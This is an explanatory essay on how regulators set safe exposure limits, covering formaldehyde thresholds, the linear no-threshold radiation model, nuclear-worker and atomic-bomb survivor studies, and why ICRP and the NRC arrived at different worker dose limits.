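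In January a federal appeals court had refused EPA's request to strike down those requirements, and in September it heard arguments in the wider case, according to Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water*. Neither proposal was final by 21 November 2026 (Jones, 2026, *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards*), so the 2024 requirements still applied.

### Chemicals that nobody has tested

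All these methods need data on the chemical, but many substances that reach food in trace amounts, for example from packaging, have never been tested in a long-term animal study. For these, regulators use a default intake called the threshold of toxicological concern, below which they assume an untested chemical is unlikely to do appreciable harm.

Ian Munro and colleagues (1996) collected no-effect levels for 613 chemicals and sorted them into three classes by molecular structure. In the class whose structures gave most reason for suspicion, 95% of chemicals had a no-effect level above 0.15 milligrams per kilogram per day. They divided this by the usual 100 and multiplied it by a body weight of 60 kilograms:

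0.15 × 60 ÷ 100 = 0.09 milligrams per day

An untested chemical of this class therefore gets a default of 90 micrograms a day, and one from the least worrying class gets 1,800. The method sets the starting point so that about one chemical in twenty has a no-effect level below it, and for those chemicals the margin is smaller than 100.

Robert Kroes and colleagues (2004) added a much lower default, 0.15 micrograms a day, for chemicals whose structure suggests that they damage DNA. For hundreds of known carcinogens, they assumed that risk falls in a straight line to zero at zero dose, and found that most would pose a lifetime risk below 1 in 1 million at this intake. They excluded a few groups, including chemicals similar to the mould toxin aflatoxin, because many chemicals in those groups would exceed that risk even at 0.15 micrograms a day. For these, they called for data on the specific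 chemical.

Regulators can use this approach instead of banning every trace of an untested chemical or ignoring it. The approach depends on untested chemicals resembling tested ones, and it still requires knowing a chemical's structure and roughly how much of it people consume.

### Formaldehyde: a line or a threshold?

Some glues and wood products give off formaldehyde, a gas that can cause cancer after many years of high exposure. In 2024 EPA's chemical assessment programme, IRIS, treated it as having no safe level and estimated a lifetime cancer risk of about 1.1 in 100,000 for every microgram per cubic metre of air. At that rate, a risk of 1 in 1 million corresponds to 0.09 micrograms per cubic metre, and ordinary outdoor air usually contains at least ten times as much.

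In December 2025 EPA's chemicals office proposed replacing the linear cancer-risk estimate for formaldehyde with a threshold. Its *Formaldehyde; Updated Draft Risk Calculation Memorandum* (2025) proposes 0.3 ppm, about 370 micrograms per cubic metre, as a level that protects people from every effect of inhaling the gas, including cancer. Under the linear IRIS estimate, breathing that concentration for a lifetime would carry a cancer risk of about 4 in 1,000.

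EPA argues that formaldehyde causes cancer mainly by injuring the lining of the nose, which then has to keep regrowing. In rats this regrowth starts only above about 1 ppm, while people's eyes and noses sting at lower concentrations. A limit that prevents stinging should therefore prevent cancer too. Most members of the agency's Science Advisory Committee on Chemicals favoured a threshold, and the World Health Organization (WHO) had accepted one in 2010.

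California's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment, OEHHA (2026), replied that formaldehyde also damages DNA directly, and that a US National Academies panel had supported this view in its review of the IRIS work. EPA counters that the panel did not carry out its own hazard assessment. EPA's 2005 guidelines prescribe a straight line between dose and risk for chemicals that damage DNA and cause mutations, and for carcinogens whose mechanism is unclear. UCSF PRHE, a research programme at the University of California, San Francisco, points out in *EPA’s proposed changes to its formaldehyde risk evaluation echo chemical industry demands* (2025) that the proposal closely follows arguments an industry panel made in 2024. This similarity is a reason to check the arguments carefully, but it doesn't make them wrong.

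Even someone who accepts that formaldehyde has a threshold can object to EPA's proposed level of 0.3 ppm. In its 2024 evaluation, EPA started from 0.5 ppm and divided by 3 for differences among people, to get 0.17 ppm. In the new draft, it starts from 0.3 ppm and divides by 1, partly because one of the studies included hypersensitive volunteers. OEHHA notes that the researchers had identified those volunteers by their reaction to carbon dioxide, not formaldehyde. WHO relied on two of the same studies but divided by 5, and its guideline of 100 micrograms per cubic metre is about a quarter of EPA's proposed level.

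The draft is also inconsistent about its evidence. EPA writes that none of its four main studies found effects at constant concentrations of 0.5 ppm or below, but its results table shows that volunteers in one of those studies reported discomfort at 0.24 and 0.4 ppm after the first two hours.

The case for a threshold is reasonable, but experts have not agreed on how formaldehyde causes cancer, and under the 2005 guidelines that disagreement favours linear extrapolation. The guidelines also allow an assessment to present results from more than one approach when each has significant biological support. EPA could therefore have published the threshold alongside a cancer estimate, but the draft contains no separate cancer estimate.

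EPA still says formaldehyde poses an unreasonable risk, but under its draft risk calculation, inhaling it would no longer count as a risk in five workplace uses. The public comment period closed on 2 February 2026, and EPA was still considering the draft when Mondaq later published *EPA Draft Risk Calculation Of Formaldehyde Marks Potential Shift In Regulatory Priorities*.

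## The linear no-threshold model and the choice of radiation dose limits

Radiation regulators first set limits by assuming a harm threshold. They later replaced that assumption with a linear model, in which risk is proportional to dose and reaches zero only at zero dose. EPA proposes a change in the opposite direction for formaldehyde.

### From tolerance dose to permissible dose

Early X-ray operators judged their exposure by their skin, which reddens after a single dose of roughly 600 roentgens. (One roentgen, an old unit of X-ray exposure, gives the body about 10 mSv.) In 1925 the physicist Arthur Mutscheller proposed that operators receive no more than a hundredth of the skin-reddening dose in 30 days. He had estimated the doses of people in well-run X-ray departments who showed no injury, then left a margin below them. Radiologists called the result a tolerance dose, because they assumed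 the body could tolerate it indefinitely:

600 ÷ 100 ÷ 30 = 0.2 roentgens per day

In 1934, an international committee recommended a limit of 0.2 roentgens a day, while its American counterpart chose half as much. Over 250 working days, 0.2 roentgens a day adds up to about 500 mSv, or 25 times the yearly limit now recommended internationally for workers.

The tolerance dose is much like a NOAEL divided by a safety factor, except that it was based on X-ray operators instead of rats. It could only protect against the harms people were looking for, and while skin reddens within weeks, a cancer can take decades to appear. In 1927 the geneticist Hermann Muller reported that X-rays cause mutations in fruit flies, and later experiments found that mutations rose in proportion to the dose, with no sign of a threshold. If inherited damage works the same way in people, there is no dose below which radiation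 is harmless.

After the Second World War, US advisers began to use the term "permissible dose" for a dose whose risk is small enough to accept. *Permissible Dose from External Sources of Ionizing Radiation*, a 1954 handbook from the US National Bureau of Standards, allowed workers 3 mSv a week, or about 150 mSv a year. By the end of the 1950s, the limit had fallen to an average of 50 mSv a year for workers and 5 mSv for the public.

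### Two kinds of harm

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) is an independent body of specialists, founded in 1928, and most countries base their radiation protection laws on its recommendations. Its *Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (1977) divided the harm from radiation into two kinds and set limits differently for each.

Tissue effects, which ICRP then called non-stochastic, include cataracts, skin damage and infertility. They get worse as the dose rises, and ICRP expected them to have a clear threshold. A regulator can prevent them altogether by keeping a person's lifetime dose below that threshold. ICRP concluded that 15 Sv spread over a working life would not cloud the lens of the eye enough to interfere with vision. Dividing this dose by 50 working years gives 0.3 Sv, which became the yearly limit for the lens.

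Even a threshold based on observations of people can be wrong. ICRP now puts the threshold for the lens of the eye at about 0.5 gray (Gy), a thirtieth of the earlier figure. (The gray measures the energy absorbed per kilogram of tissue. For X-rays and gamma rays, 1 Gy corresponds to 1 Sv.) The US limit for the lens is still 150 mSv a year. A worker at that limit would accumulate 0.5 Sv in under four years, although the NRC points out that the annual limit is less than half the new threshold. Spreading 0.5 Sv over 50 working years, as ICRP did with the old threshold, would give a limit of 10 mSv a year.

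Stochastic effects, chiefly cancer, become more likely as the dose rises but not more severe. A cancer caused by a small dose is no milder than one caused by a large dose. For these effects ICRP used the linear no-threshold (LNT) model:

added risk = coefficient × dose

ICRP's coefficient for fatal cancer was 0.01 per sievert, so a dose of 10 mSv would add a risk of 1 in 10,000. McLean and colleagues' estimate of about one extra cancer per 100 people at 100 mSv implies a coefficient ten times as high. Their estimate includes non-fatal cancers, and studies of atomic-bomb survivors had raised risk estimates since ICRP set its coefficient.

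The linear model also makes limits easier to administer because each millisievert adds the same risk, whatever dose a person has already received. ICRP could therefore limit man-made exposure without counting natural radiation or medical X-rays. If there were a threshold, the dose a person could safely receive at work would depend on how much they had already received from those other sources.

ICRP could also add up the risks to different organs. It estimated that the thyroid accounts for 3% of the stochastic risk from a dose to the whole body. A dose to the thyroid alone would have to reach 50 ÷ 0.03 ≈ 1,700 mSv to carry the same risk as 50 mSv to the whole body. Tissue effects would become a concern well below that dose, so ICRP capped the yearly dose to any single tissue at 500 mSv.

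### The comparison with safe industries

To decide how much risk was acceptable, ICRP compared radiation work with industries that had a reputation for safety, where work killed on average no more than 1 in 10,000 workers a year. It had found that where employers followed its recommendations, including the yearly limit of 50 mSv, large groups of workers received about 5 mSv a year on average. Its coefficient gives these yearly risks of fatal cancer:

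worker at the limit: 0.01 × 0.05 Sv = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000

worker at the average dose: 0.01 × 0.005 Sv = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000

The average radiation worker therefore ran half the risk that ICRP accepted for a safe industry, but a worker at the dose limit ran five times the accepted risk. ICRP put the risk of serious hereditary disease in the next two generations at 0.004 per sievert. Including it raises the average worker's figure to 0.00007, which is still below 1 in 10,000.

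The comparison with safe industries supports the average dose much better than it supports the limit. ICRP replied that safe industries also have some jobs that are riskier than average, and that few people receive the maximum dose every year. Someone who received that dose every year for 45 years would have an added fatal cancer risk of about 2.3%. ICRP therefore required a careful cost-benefit analysis before an employer kept many workers near the limit for long.

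The comparison also looks different if one counts lost time instead of deaths. ICRP estimated that a fatal accident at work costs about 30 years of life, and that non-fatal accidents cost an industry about as much time again. A fatal cancer caused by radiation at work costs only about 10 years, because it usually comes late in life. The yearly loss per worker is then:

safe industry: 0.0001 × (30 + 30) = 0.006 years, or about 2.2 days

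radiation worker at the limit: 0.0005 × 10 = 0.005 years, or about 1.8 days

By this measure, even a worker exposed at the dose limit is slightly better off than the average worker in an industry that barely qualifies as safe. ICRP thought such an index could show only broad differences in risk, but the example shows how much the comparison depends on the choice of measure.

The 50 mSv limit was also about 20 years older than this justification, much as the safety factor of 100 was older than its division into 10 × 10, so ICRP was checking an existing number rather than deriving a new one. The check was still useful because the limit could have failed it. It also tied the limit to an estimate of risk, which gave ICRP a reason to lower the limit in 1990, after the estimates had risen.

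For the public, ICRP looked at risks that people can do little to avoid, such as those of public transport. It concluded that a yearly risk of death between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 100,000 would probably be acceptable. Under ICRP's risk coefficient, a dose of 1 mSv a year carries a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000. ICRP still kept the limit for the most exposed groups at 5 mSv a year, because it expected the average dose to stay below 0.5 mSv. It made 1 mSv the main limit in 1985.

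The NRC used similar reasoning in its 1991 rule, which again set the worker limit at 50 mSv. By its own later account, it chose the limit so that workers' risk of dying from radiation-induced cancer would roughly equal the risk of death in other industries. In the final text, which Taylor (1990) sent to the commissioners in *Transmittal of Revised Part 20*, the NRC conceded that nobody had firmly established whether very low doses cause cancer. It kept the linear no-threshold model because it had no convincing evidence of a threshold or of a benefit from low doses.

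Anyone who wanted the NRC to abandon the linear no-threshold model had to show that low doses were harmless, whereas in the benzene case the regulator bore the burden of proof.

### Why studies lose power below 100 mGy

Studies of people exposed to high doses clearly show extra cancers. In its 2007 recommendations, which the NRC quotes, ICRP wrote that the risk among atomic-bomb survivors is proportional to dose down to about 100 milligrays (mGy). Below that dose, ordinary variation in cancer rates and small biases make any effect increasingly hard to detect.

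If the LNT model is right, the number of people needed to detect extra cancers is inversely proportional to the square of the dose, so a study at a tenth of the dose needs 100 times as many people. This is because the number of extra cancers is proportional to both the dose and the group's size, while the chance variation in the number of ordinary cancers grows only with the square root of the group's size. Vanmarcke's figure for 100 mSv was two matched groups of 100,000 people, so each group would need 10 million people at 10 mSv and a billion at 1 mSv.

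A larger study doesn't remove bias. A dose of 10 mGy is expected to increase cancer deaths by around half a percent. A slight difference in smoking between the groups being compared could produce a larger gap in cancer deaths, and enrolling more people would only make the estimate of that gap more precise.

### The study of nuclear workers

Nuclear workers are a good group to study because they receive their doses slowly over many years and wear badges that record them. *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers* (Richardson, Leuraud and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest update so far of the International Nuclear Workers Study (INWORKS). The study combined records for 309,932 workers in France, Britain and the United States, followed for an average of 35 years. By the end of that period, 103,553 workers had died, 28,089 of them from solid cancers, which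 exclude leukaemia and other cancers of the blood-forming and lymphatic systems.

The researchers compared workers with different doses but of the same country, sex, age, period of birth, social class and length of employment. They ignored doses from the most recent 10 years, since a cancer takes time to develop and kill. Their model was

death rate = baseline rate × (1 + β × cumulative dose)

and they estimated β at 0.52 per gray, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.27 to 0.77. A cumulative dose of 100 mGy thus raises the death rate from solid cancer by about 5%. The average worker had received only about 18 mGy, which implies an increase of about 1%. Very roughly, the study was looking for 300 extra deaths among 28,000.

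The team then repeated the analysis without the workers, or periods of their lives, above a given cumulative dose:

| Cumulative doses included | Increase in death rate per gray | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 52% | 27% to 77% |
| Up to 200 mGy | 97% | 55% to 139% |
| Up to 100 mGy | 112% | 45% to 180% |
| Up to 50 mGy | 138% | 20% to 260% |
| Up to 20 mGy | 130% | −133% to 406% |

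A threshold near 100 mGy would make the curve flat below that dose, but the slope estimates are higher there than over the full range, so these results are hard to reconcile with such a threshold. They can't exclude one at 10 or 20 mGy, because the last interval runs from a large protective effect to a slope eight times the main estimate.

The main weakness of INWORKS is that it has no information on who smoked. Richardson and colleagues checked for the effect of smoking indirectly. When they left out lung cancer, the increase fell only slightly, to 46% per gray. They also looked at chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which smoking causes but low doses of radiation are not known to cause, and found an increase of 12% per gray (interval −43% to 68%). That interval is so wide that the second check is weak by itself. The first is more persuasive, though smoking causes other cancers too.

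The estimates also vary with the date of hiring, from an increase of 20% per gray among workers hired before 1958 to 122% among those hired later. Less accurate early badges may explain part of the difference, but the researchers warn that the groups may differ in other ways. Someone who trusts only the modern records would conclude that the risk is more than twice the headline figure, while a sceptic could argue that a sixfold difference between periods must reflect something besides radiation.

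Most other studies of workers also find that the risk rises with dose, but their estimates of how steeply it rises differ. Haylock, Gillies and colleagues (2018), in *Cancer mortality and incidence following external occupational radiation exposure*, found an increase of 28% per sievert among 167,003 British radiation workers, many of whom are also in INWORKS. A study of workers at Mayak, the Soviet plutonium complex, found a slope a quarter to a third of that in INWORKS, though many of its early doses are uncertain. In 2024 the INWORKS team reported that deaths from leukaemia also rise with dose, by about 270% per gray. Leukaemia is much rarer than solid cancer, so the same percentage increase adds fewer deaths.

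### Repair, adaptation and hormesis

Critics of the LNT model argue either that its line is too steep at low doses or that radiation below some low dose is harmless or even beneficial.

ICRP itself took the first claim seriously in 1977. In many experiments the effect *E* of a dose *D* follows a curve of the form

*E* = *aD* + *bD*²

At high doses the squared term dominates, while at low doses the effect is nearly proportional to dose. If *a* and *b* are equal, the two terms contribute equally at 1 Gy, and a straight line from that point to zero has twice the true slope at low doses. Radiation scientists correct for this by dividing the slope by a factor whose value, the NRC acknowledges, depends partly on judgement. INWORKS found no sign that workers' slowly accumulated doses do less harm per gray than the sudden doses from the atomic bombs.

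The ICRP warned that exaggerating the risk of radiation could lead people to choose more dangerous alternatives, so an overestimate isn't automatically the safe choice.

The case for a threshold usually begins with DNA repair. Cells constantly repair their DNA, and badly damaged cells often destroy themselves before they can become cancerous. Critics of the linear no-threshold model argue that these defences can cope with a small dose and that only a large one overwhelms them.

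Defenders of the LNT model reply that radiation arrives in separate tracks. At a sufficiently low dose, most cells have no track and the rest have one. Halving the dose halves the number of cells with a track but does not change what happens inside each of them. If a single track has any chance of starting a cancer, the risk should be proportional to dose in this range. Repair that is 99.9% effective would make the dose-response line a thousand times less steep, but it would not create a threshold. NRC staff used a version of this argument in 2012, when they considered a threshold unlikely because it would require either perfect repair or single tracks that cannot cause harm.

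The adaptive response is harder to dismiss. In 1984 Olivieri, Bodycote and Wolff grew human white blood cells with a little radioactive material and then gave them a large dose of X-rays. These cells had fewer chromosome breaks than cells given only the X-rays. If a small dose improves repair in general, radiation tracks no longer act independently, and the cells might also repair damage not caused by radiation. However, the experiment measured chromosome breaks in cultured cells soon after a small dose. It doesn't establish that people who receive small doses for decades get fewer cancers.

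Some critics of the linear no-threshold model claim that low doses of radiation protect health, an idea known as hormesis. *Overview of Biological, Epidemiological, and Clinical Evidence of Radiation Hormesis* describes studies in which regions with more natural radiation had less cancer, but notes that many of these regions are at high altitude and have cleaner air. In Misasa, a Japanese spa town known for its radon, residents had unusually low cancer mortality. Six years later, researchers compared residents whose homes had high and low radon levels and found no difference. The second comparison is better evidence because it involves people in the same area.

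In 2015 the NRC received three petitions to abandon the LNT model, largely on the basis of hormesis. The petitioners asked the agency to double the worker limit to 100 mSv a year, raise the public limit to the same level and end the lower limits for children and pregnant women. The NRC rejected the petitions in 2021 because it found no compelling evidence for hormesis and no authoritative scientific advisory body that supported using it as a basis for regulation. Granting the petitions would have required much stronger evidence than proof that a threshold exists, because a hundredfold increase in the public limit is defensible only if 100 mSv every year, from infancy, does little or no harm.

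The toxicologist Edward Calabrese accuses Muller of misleading the audience of his 1946 Nobel lecture, in which Muller declared that there was no threshold for mutations. Calabrese found letters showing that, shortly before the lecture, Muller had seen an experiment by Ernst Caspari in which fruit flies exposed slowly to radiation showed no clear increase in mutations. He also accuses a National Academy of Sciences panel on genetics of misrepresenting the evidence when it endorsed a linear model in 1956. Jan Beyea replied in 2016 that the panel had not been corrupt and that later panels had reached their own conclusions from data on mice and people.

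Calabrese's history may be a good reason to distrust how confidently some geneticists spoke in the 1940s and 1950s. But even if he is right about Muller, the case for the LNT model now rests mainly on human cancer data that did not exist then, and the fact that a bad argument helped to establish the model doesn't show where a threshold lies.

### The NRC's decision on a threshold for cancer

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider the LNT model and to consider "determinate" radiation limits. The order claimed that the model lacked a sound scientific basis (Zhang, 2026, *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*). To set a determinate limit, a regulator finds the harm threshold, subtracts a margin and treats any dose below the result as safe. The NRC already sets limits this way for skin damage.

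In its proposed rule of July 2026, the NRC concluded that the evidence did not support a dose limit based on a threshold for cancer. There is no scientific consensus on a threshold, and the agency repeated its staff's 2012 argument about imperfect repair of radiation damage. It also noted that cataracts, long a standard example of an effect with a threshold, may have a lower threshold than scientists had thought, or none. It found no alternative to the LNT model that had enough support and was ready for regulatory use.

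The NRC found that nobody can yet identify a safe dose, which is different from finding that none exists. The agency calls it "overly simplistic" to conclude that even the lowest dose raises the risk of cancer, because the margin of error at low doses includes zero. Some of its critics and supporters suggest a stronger conclusion. Edwin Lyman, for example, in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026), credits the NRC with reaffirming that no level of radiation is safe.

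The NRC therefore proposed to keep the linear model and the general dose limits for workers and the public, but drop the separate requirement to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable. In *NRC Proposes Overhaul of Radiation Protection Framework*, Kriha, Hill and Craddock (2026) expect that keeping the model will help the rule survive legal challenges, because the agency had reached the same conclusion in 2021 and little new evidence had appeared since.

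A determinate limit might not have given the nuclear industry the relief that the order was meant to provide. According to a 2020 analysis cited by the NRC, the threshold for cancer, if one exists, is no higher than 10 mSv. A limit below 10 mSv could allow the public more than the present 1 mSv a year, but it would cut the yearly maximum for workers to less than a fifth of its present level.

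## How revised estimates from atomic-bomb survivors tightened dose limits

In 1990 ICRP cut its recommended limit for radiation workers from 50 mSv a year to an average of 20. The evidence for the change came from the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, who had received much larger doses in an instant 45 years earlier. Studies of workers were still too imprecise to justify it.

### The Life Span Study

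The Life Span Study follows more than 90,000 survivors of the two bombs and records the date and cause of each death. The Radiation Effects Research Foundation, a joint Japanese and American institute in Hiroshima, runs it. The study probably covers about half of the survivors who were within 2.5 kilometres of the point beneath the explosion, according to Gentner's *Report on the Recently-Updated Study of Cancer Mortality in the A-Bomb Survivors*. Its records of deaths start in 1950, so they miss anyone who died of leukaemia in the first five years after the bombings.

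None of the survivors wore a badge that measured radiation, so researchers had to reconstruct their doses. They asked survivors where they had been and what had stood between them and the bomb. They then estimated how much radiation had reached that spot, how much the walls had stopped, and how much had passed through the body to each organ.

Nobody can tell a cancer caused by radiation from any other cancer, so the researchers compare death rates between survivors with higher and lower doses, including people who received almost none. By 1985 they estimated that radiation had caused about 340 deaths among the 76,000 survivors for whom they had recalculated doses, 260 from solid cancers and 80 from leukaemia.

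*1990 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (1991) treats the survivor study as the main source on cancer risk because it includes both sexes, all ages and a very wide range of doses, spread fairly evenly through the body. But the survivors received their doses all at once, and the excess of cancers was statistically significant only above about 200 mSv, which a worker exposed at the old limit would have taken four years to accumulate.

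### New doses for the same deaths

Estimates of the survivors' doses have been revised several times. In 1965, a more refined set called T65D replaced a tentative set from 1957 (Kerr, 1998, in *Development of A-Bomb Survivor Dosimetry*). T65D relied almost wholly on measurements instead of calculations from physics. About 15 years later, critics challenged it, partly because new methods had made such calculations possible (Kaul, 1998, in *The Origin of DS86*). American and Japanese scientists then produced a new system, DS86, which the foundation received in spring 1986.

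The main difference for risk estimates was that DS86 assigned the survivors much smaller doses of neutrons. Neutrons do more damage than gamma rays for the same absorbed energy, so researchers multiply the neutron dose by a weight before adding the two. Suppose the old system gave a survivor 1.00 Gy of gamma rays and 0.05 Gy of neutrons, and the new one gives 1.04 and 0.01. (These figures are invented.) With a neutron weight of 10, the weighted doses are:

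old: 1.00 + 10 × 0.05 = 1.50 Sv

new: 1.04 + 10 × 0.01 = 1.14 Sv

The number of cancer deaths has not changed, but researchers now divide it by a smaller dose, so the estimated risk per sievert rises by about 30%. With a neutron weight of 1, the old and new dose totals are both 1.05, so the estimated risk stays the same.

Preston and Pierce (1987), in *The effect of changes in dosimetry on cancer mortality risk estimates*, made this comparison with the real doses:

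| Weight given to neutrons | Rise in estimated risk, cancers other than leukaemia | Rise in estimated risk, leukaemia |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost none | almost none |
| 10 | 30% | 80% |
| 20 | 72% | 136% |

Researchers could not determine the right weight from the survivor data, and the new doses made it even harder to estimate. The effect of the correction therefore depended on a weight drawn mainly from experiments on animals and cells. The new doses did not change which cancers researchers linked to radiation, according to *Studies of the mortality of A-bomb survivors. 9. Mortality, 1950-1985*.

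### Deaths still to come

The survivors were also getting older. Between 1975 and 1985, the estimated number of solid cancer deaths due to radiation rose from 135 to 260, while leukaemia deaths rose only from 70 to 80. Leukaemia had mostly appeared early, but many of the solid cancer deaths came more than thirty years after exposure.

People who were children in 1945 were only then reaching the ages at which cancer is common, and they seemed to be the most sensitive. A dose of 1 Gy more than doubled the death rate from cancers other than leukaemia among survivors who were under 10 when the bombs fell, compared with an 11% increase among those who were 50 or older.

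About 60% of the group was still alive around 1990, so estimates of lifetime risk had to include future deaths. Researchers could predict these with two simple models. The additive model assumes that, after an initial delay, a dose adds the same number of cancer deaths every year. The multiplicative model assumes that a dose raises the normal cancer death rate by the same percentage every year.

The difference is large because cancer becomes much more common with age. Suppose that cancer normally kills 2 in 1,000 people a year at age 50 and 12 in 1,000 at age 75, and that a dose has added 0.5 deaths per 1,000 at age 50. The additive model also predicts 0.5 extra deaths per 1,000 at age 75. The multiplicative model predicts 3 extra deaths per 1,000, because the dose raised the rate at age 50 by a quarter and the model applies the same proportional increase at age 75.

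Over a lifetime, the multiplicative model gave about twice as many deaths as the additive model. ICRP had preferred the additive model in 1977, but by 1990 most of the evidence no longer fitted it. ICRP therefore relied mainly on the multiplicative model for cancers other than leukaemia, though it acknowledged that the percentage increase in risk might not last into old age. Neither model fitted the survivors exposed as young children.

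The choice of model changes the estimated years of life lost less than it changes the number of deaths. The multiplicative model gives twice as many extra deaths as the additive one, but they come later, so each shortens life by about 13 years instead of 20. The total years lost are therefore only about 30% higher.

### From 1.25% to 4% per sievert

In 1977 ICRP estimated the risk of fatal cancer at roughly 1% per sievert, or 1.25% when it added up its figures for separate organs. In 1990 it raised its estimate to 5% per sievert for the whole population and 4% for workers, who do not include children.

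ICRP did not publish an exact breakdown of the increase, but its statements allow a rough one. In 1987 it estimated that the new doses raised the risk by a factor of about 1.4, and that the new doses and longer follow-up together raised it by a factor of about 2, so the follow-up and some smaller changes account for another 1.4. The multiplicative model then doubles the result:

1.25% × 1.4 × 1.4 × 2 ≈ 4.9%

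This is close to the 5% that ICRP adopted for the whole population. The match is partly coincidence, because ICRP also changed other parts of its method, such as its allowance for people who die of something else first. But this calculation suggests that the new way of predicting future deaths raised the estimate more than the corrected doses did. The longer follow-up added deaths to the count and gave researchers a reason to change the model.

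The new coefficients still depended heavily on judgement. The survivor data implied a risk of about 8% per sievert for people of working age. ICRP divided this by 2, as the usual correction for small or slow doses, and called the choice of 2 "somewhat arbitrary". A US National Academies committee had made no such reduction for solid cancers the same year. If ICRP had followed the committee, its figure for workers would have been nearly twice as high.

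There was also an argument for a lower figure. The French Academy of Sciences had criticised the reliance on Japanese data alone, and a study of 14,106 British patients given X-rays for a spinal disease found only about half as many extra cancer deaths for the same dose. ICRP thought this result agreed fairly well with the Japanese data, since the patients were ill and only parts of their bodies had been irradiated. Averaging the two results would have lowered the coefficient by about a quarter, much less than it had risen since 1977.

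### The first response

ICRP discussed the revised dose estimates in Como, Italy, in September 1987. Its *Statement from the 1987 Como Meeting* (1988) accepts that the estimated risk for a population of all ages had roughly doubled, but concludes that the smaller increase for workers did not by itself justify lowering their dose limit. ICRP also left its limits for the public unchanged, having already lowered the main one in 1985. It recognised that a multiplicative model could raise the risk estimates much further, but wanted to wait for reviews of this question.

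It expected the delay to do little harm, because employers also had to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, which usually meant far below the limit. This argument was fair for the average worker but weaker for workers near the limit. ICRP itself wrote in 1990 that limits are needed partly to protect people when employers misjudge what is reasonably achievable.

Britain's National Radiological Protection Board, which advised the government, acted sooner. By the end of November 1987 it had issued interim guidance that took Preston and Pierce's results into account. The board recommended keeping workers' doses below an average of 15 mSv a year, but the legal limit remained at 50. In December an MP asked whether the government would lower it to 15. The minister replied that a working group, which had first met six days earlier, would consider the guidance, according to Hansard (1987),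 the official record of Parliament.

A defence minister told Parliament that his department's exposure records would show which workers had averages above the new 15 mSv level (Hansard, 1987). The guidance could therefore prompt checks on those workers before it became law, while the binding limit stayed unchanged. In April 1990 the proposals were still only at public consultation (Hansard, 1990).

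### Choosing 20 mSv

In its 1990 recommendations, ICRP dropped the comparison with safe industries that it had used in 1977. It considered the comparison unsatisfactory, partly because safety standards differ between countries and change over time, and partly because it saw little reason to believe that society expects the same level of safety in every industry.

Instead it asked what would happen to people who received a given dose every year from age 18 to 65, and at what dose the consequences would become unacceptable. It set out the consequences of four candidate doses:

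| | 10 mSv a year | 20 mSv a year | 30 mSv a year | 50 mSv a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate lifetime dose | 0.5 Sv | 1.0 Sv | 1.4 Sv | 2.4 Sv |
| Chance of dying from a cancer caused by the radiation | 1.8% | 3.6% | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| Allowance for non-fatal cancers | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| Allowance for hereditary effects | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| Total harm (rounded) | 2.5% | 5% | 7.5% | 12% |
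| Years lost by each person who dies | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Average loss of life expectancy at age 18 | 0.2 years | 0.5 years | 0.7 years | 1.1 years |

In the allowances, less severe harms count as a fraction of a death. The allowance for hereditary effects comes from experiments on animals and plants, because nobody had identified hereditary effects of radiation in people.

ICRP judged that 50 mSv a year was probably too high. It thought most people would find a more than 8% chance of dying because of their job excessive, especially in fairly new occupations that ought to be "setting an example". It settled on a lifetime dose of about 1 Sv, or roughly 20 mSv a year over 47 working years.

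The table is good evidence against a limit of 50, but much weaker evidence for choosing 20 over 10 or 30. The risks rise roughly in proportion to dose, with no sudden jump. ICRP acknowledged that none of the measures gave a clear boundary and that its approach was "inevitably subjective". It did not explain why a 3.6% chance of death was just tolerable and 5.3% was not.

The new limit also accepted a higher estimated risk than the old one had. With the 1977 estimates, a working life at 50 mSv a year appeared to carry a 2.9% chance of fatal cancer, compared with 3.6% at 20 mSv under the new estimates. Keeping the risk per year at the limit where ICRP had believed it to be would have required a limit of about

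50 × 1.25 ÷ 4 ≈ 16 mSv a year

which is close to the British advice. ICRP replied in advance to this kind of calculation. It had not used the 2.9% figure to choose the old limit, so it saw no reason to preserve it. Still, a worker who had thought the old risk was the most anyone should accept could fairly ask why the acceptable risk had gone up.

ICRP then had to turn a lifetime dose into a rule that employers could follow. It rejected a lifetime limit, partly because it was unclear what should happen to the career of someone who reached it early. A strict yearly limit seemed too inflexible, so ICRP recommended no more than 100 mSv over five years, with no more than 50 in any single year. A worker who receives 40 mSv in one year, for example, can receive only 60 more over the other four.

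A 1996 European Union directive required member states to adopt these limits, and Britain's legal limit of 20 mSv took effect in 2000, about 14 years after DS86 became available. *Effect of recent changes in atomic bomb survivor dosimetry on cancer mortality* (Preston, Pierce and colleagues, 2004) reports that a newer system, DS02, raised the survivors' estimated gamma-ray doses by about 10%, which slightly lowers the estimated risk per sievert. ICRP kept its limits when it revised its recommendations in 2007.

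### Why the United States kept 50 mSv

The NRC spent the 1980s turning ICRP's 1977 recommendations into American rules and finished in 1991, just after ICRP had replaced them. The NRC adopted the public limit of 1 mSv but rejected the lower limit for workers. In its 2026 proposal, the NRC cites only its "regulatory experience" to explain that decision.

The American limit therefore still allows a dose that ICRP considers too high to receive every year. At a risk of 4% per sievert, each year at 50 mSv adds a 1 in 500 chance of eventually dying of cancer, compared with 1 in 1,250 at 20 mSv.

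In December 2008, NRC staff recommended aligning the rules with ICRP's latest recommendations. The commissioners asked the staff to consult the industry and others and to develop a technical basis. In 2012 the commissioners approved work on updating the dose calculation methods, but refused to let the staff develop a case for a lower worker limit. A 2014 public notice about the remaining project drew 90 individual comments and about 3,000 form letters. Most commenters opposed the changes, largely because they doubted that the safety benefits justified the cost. The NRC dropped the project in December 2016 while reordering its priorities, and concluded that the existing rules still gave adequate protection.

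If very few workers receive more than 20 mSv a year, the commenters had a point, because a lower limit would prevent few cancers. But it would cost most employers little, since they would already comply. The cost would fall mainly on employers who still give some workers higher doses, and a limit is meant to protect those workers.

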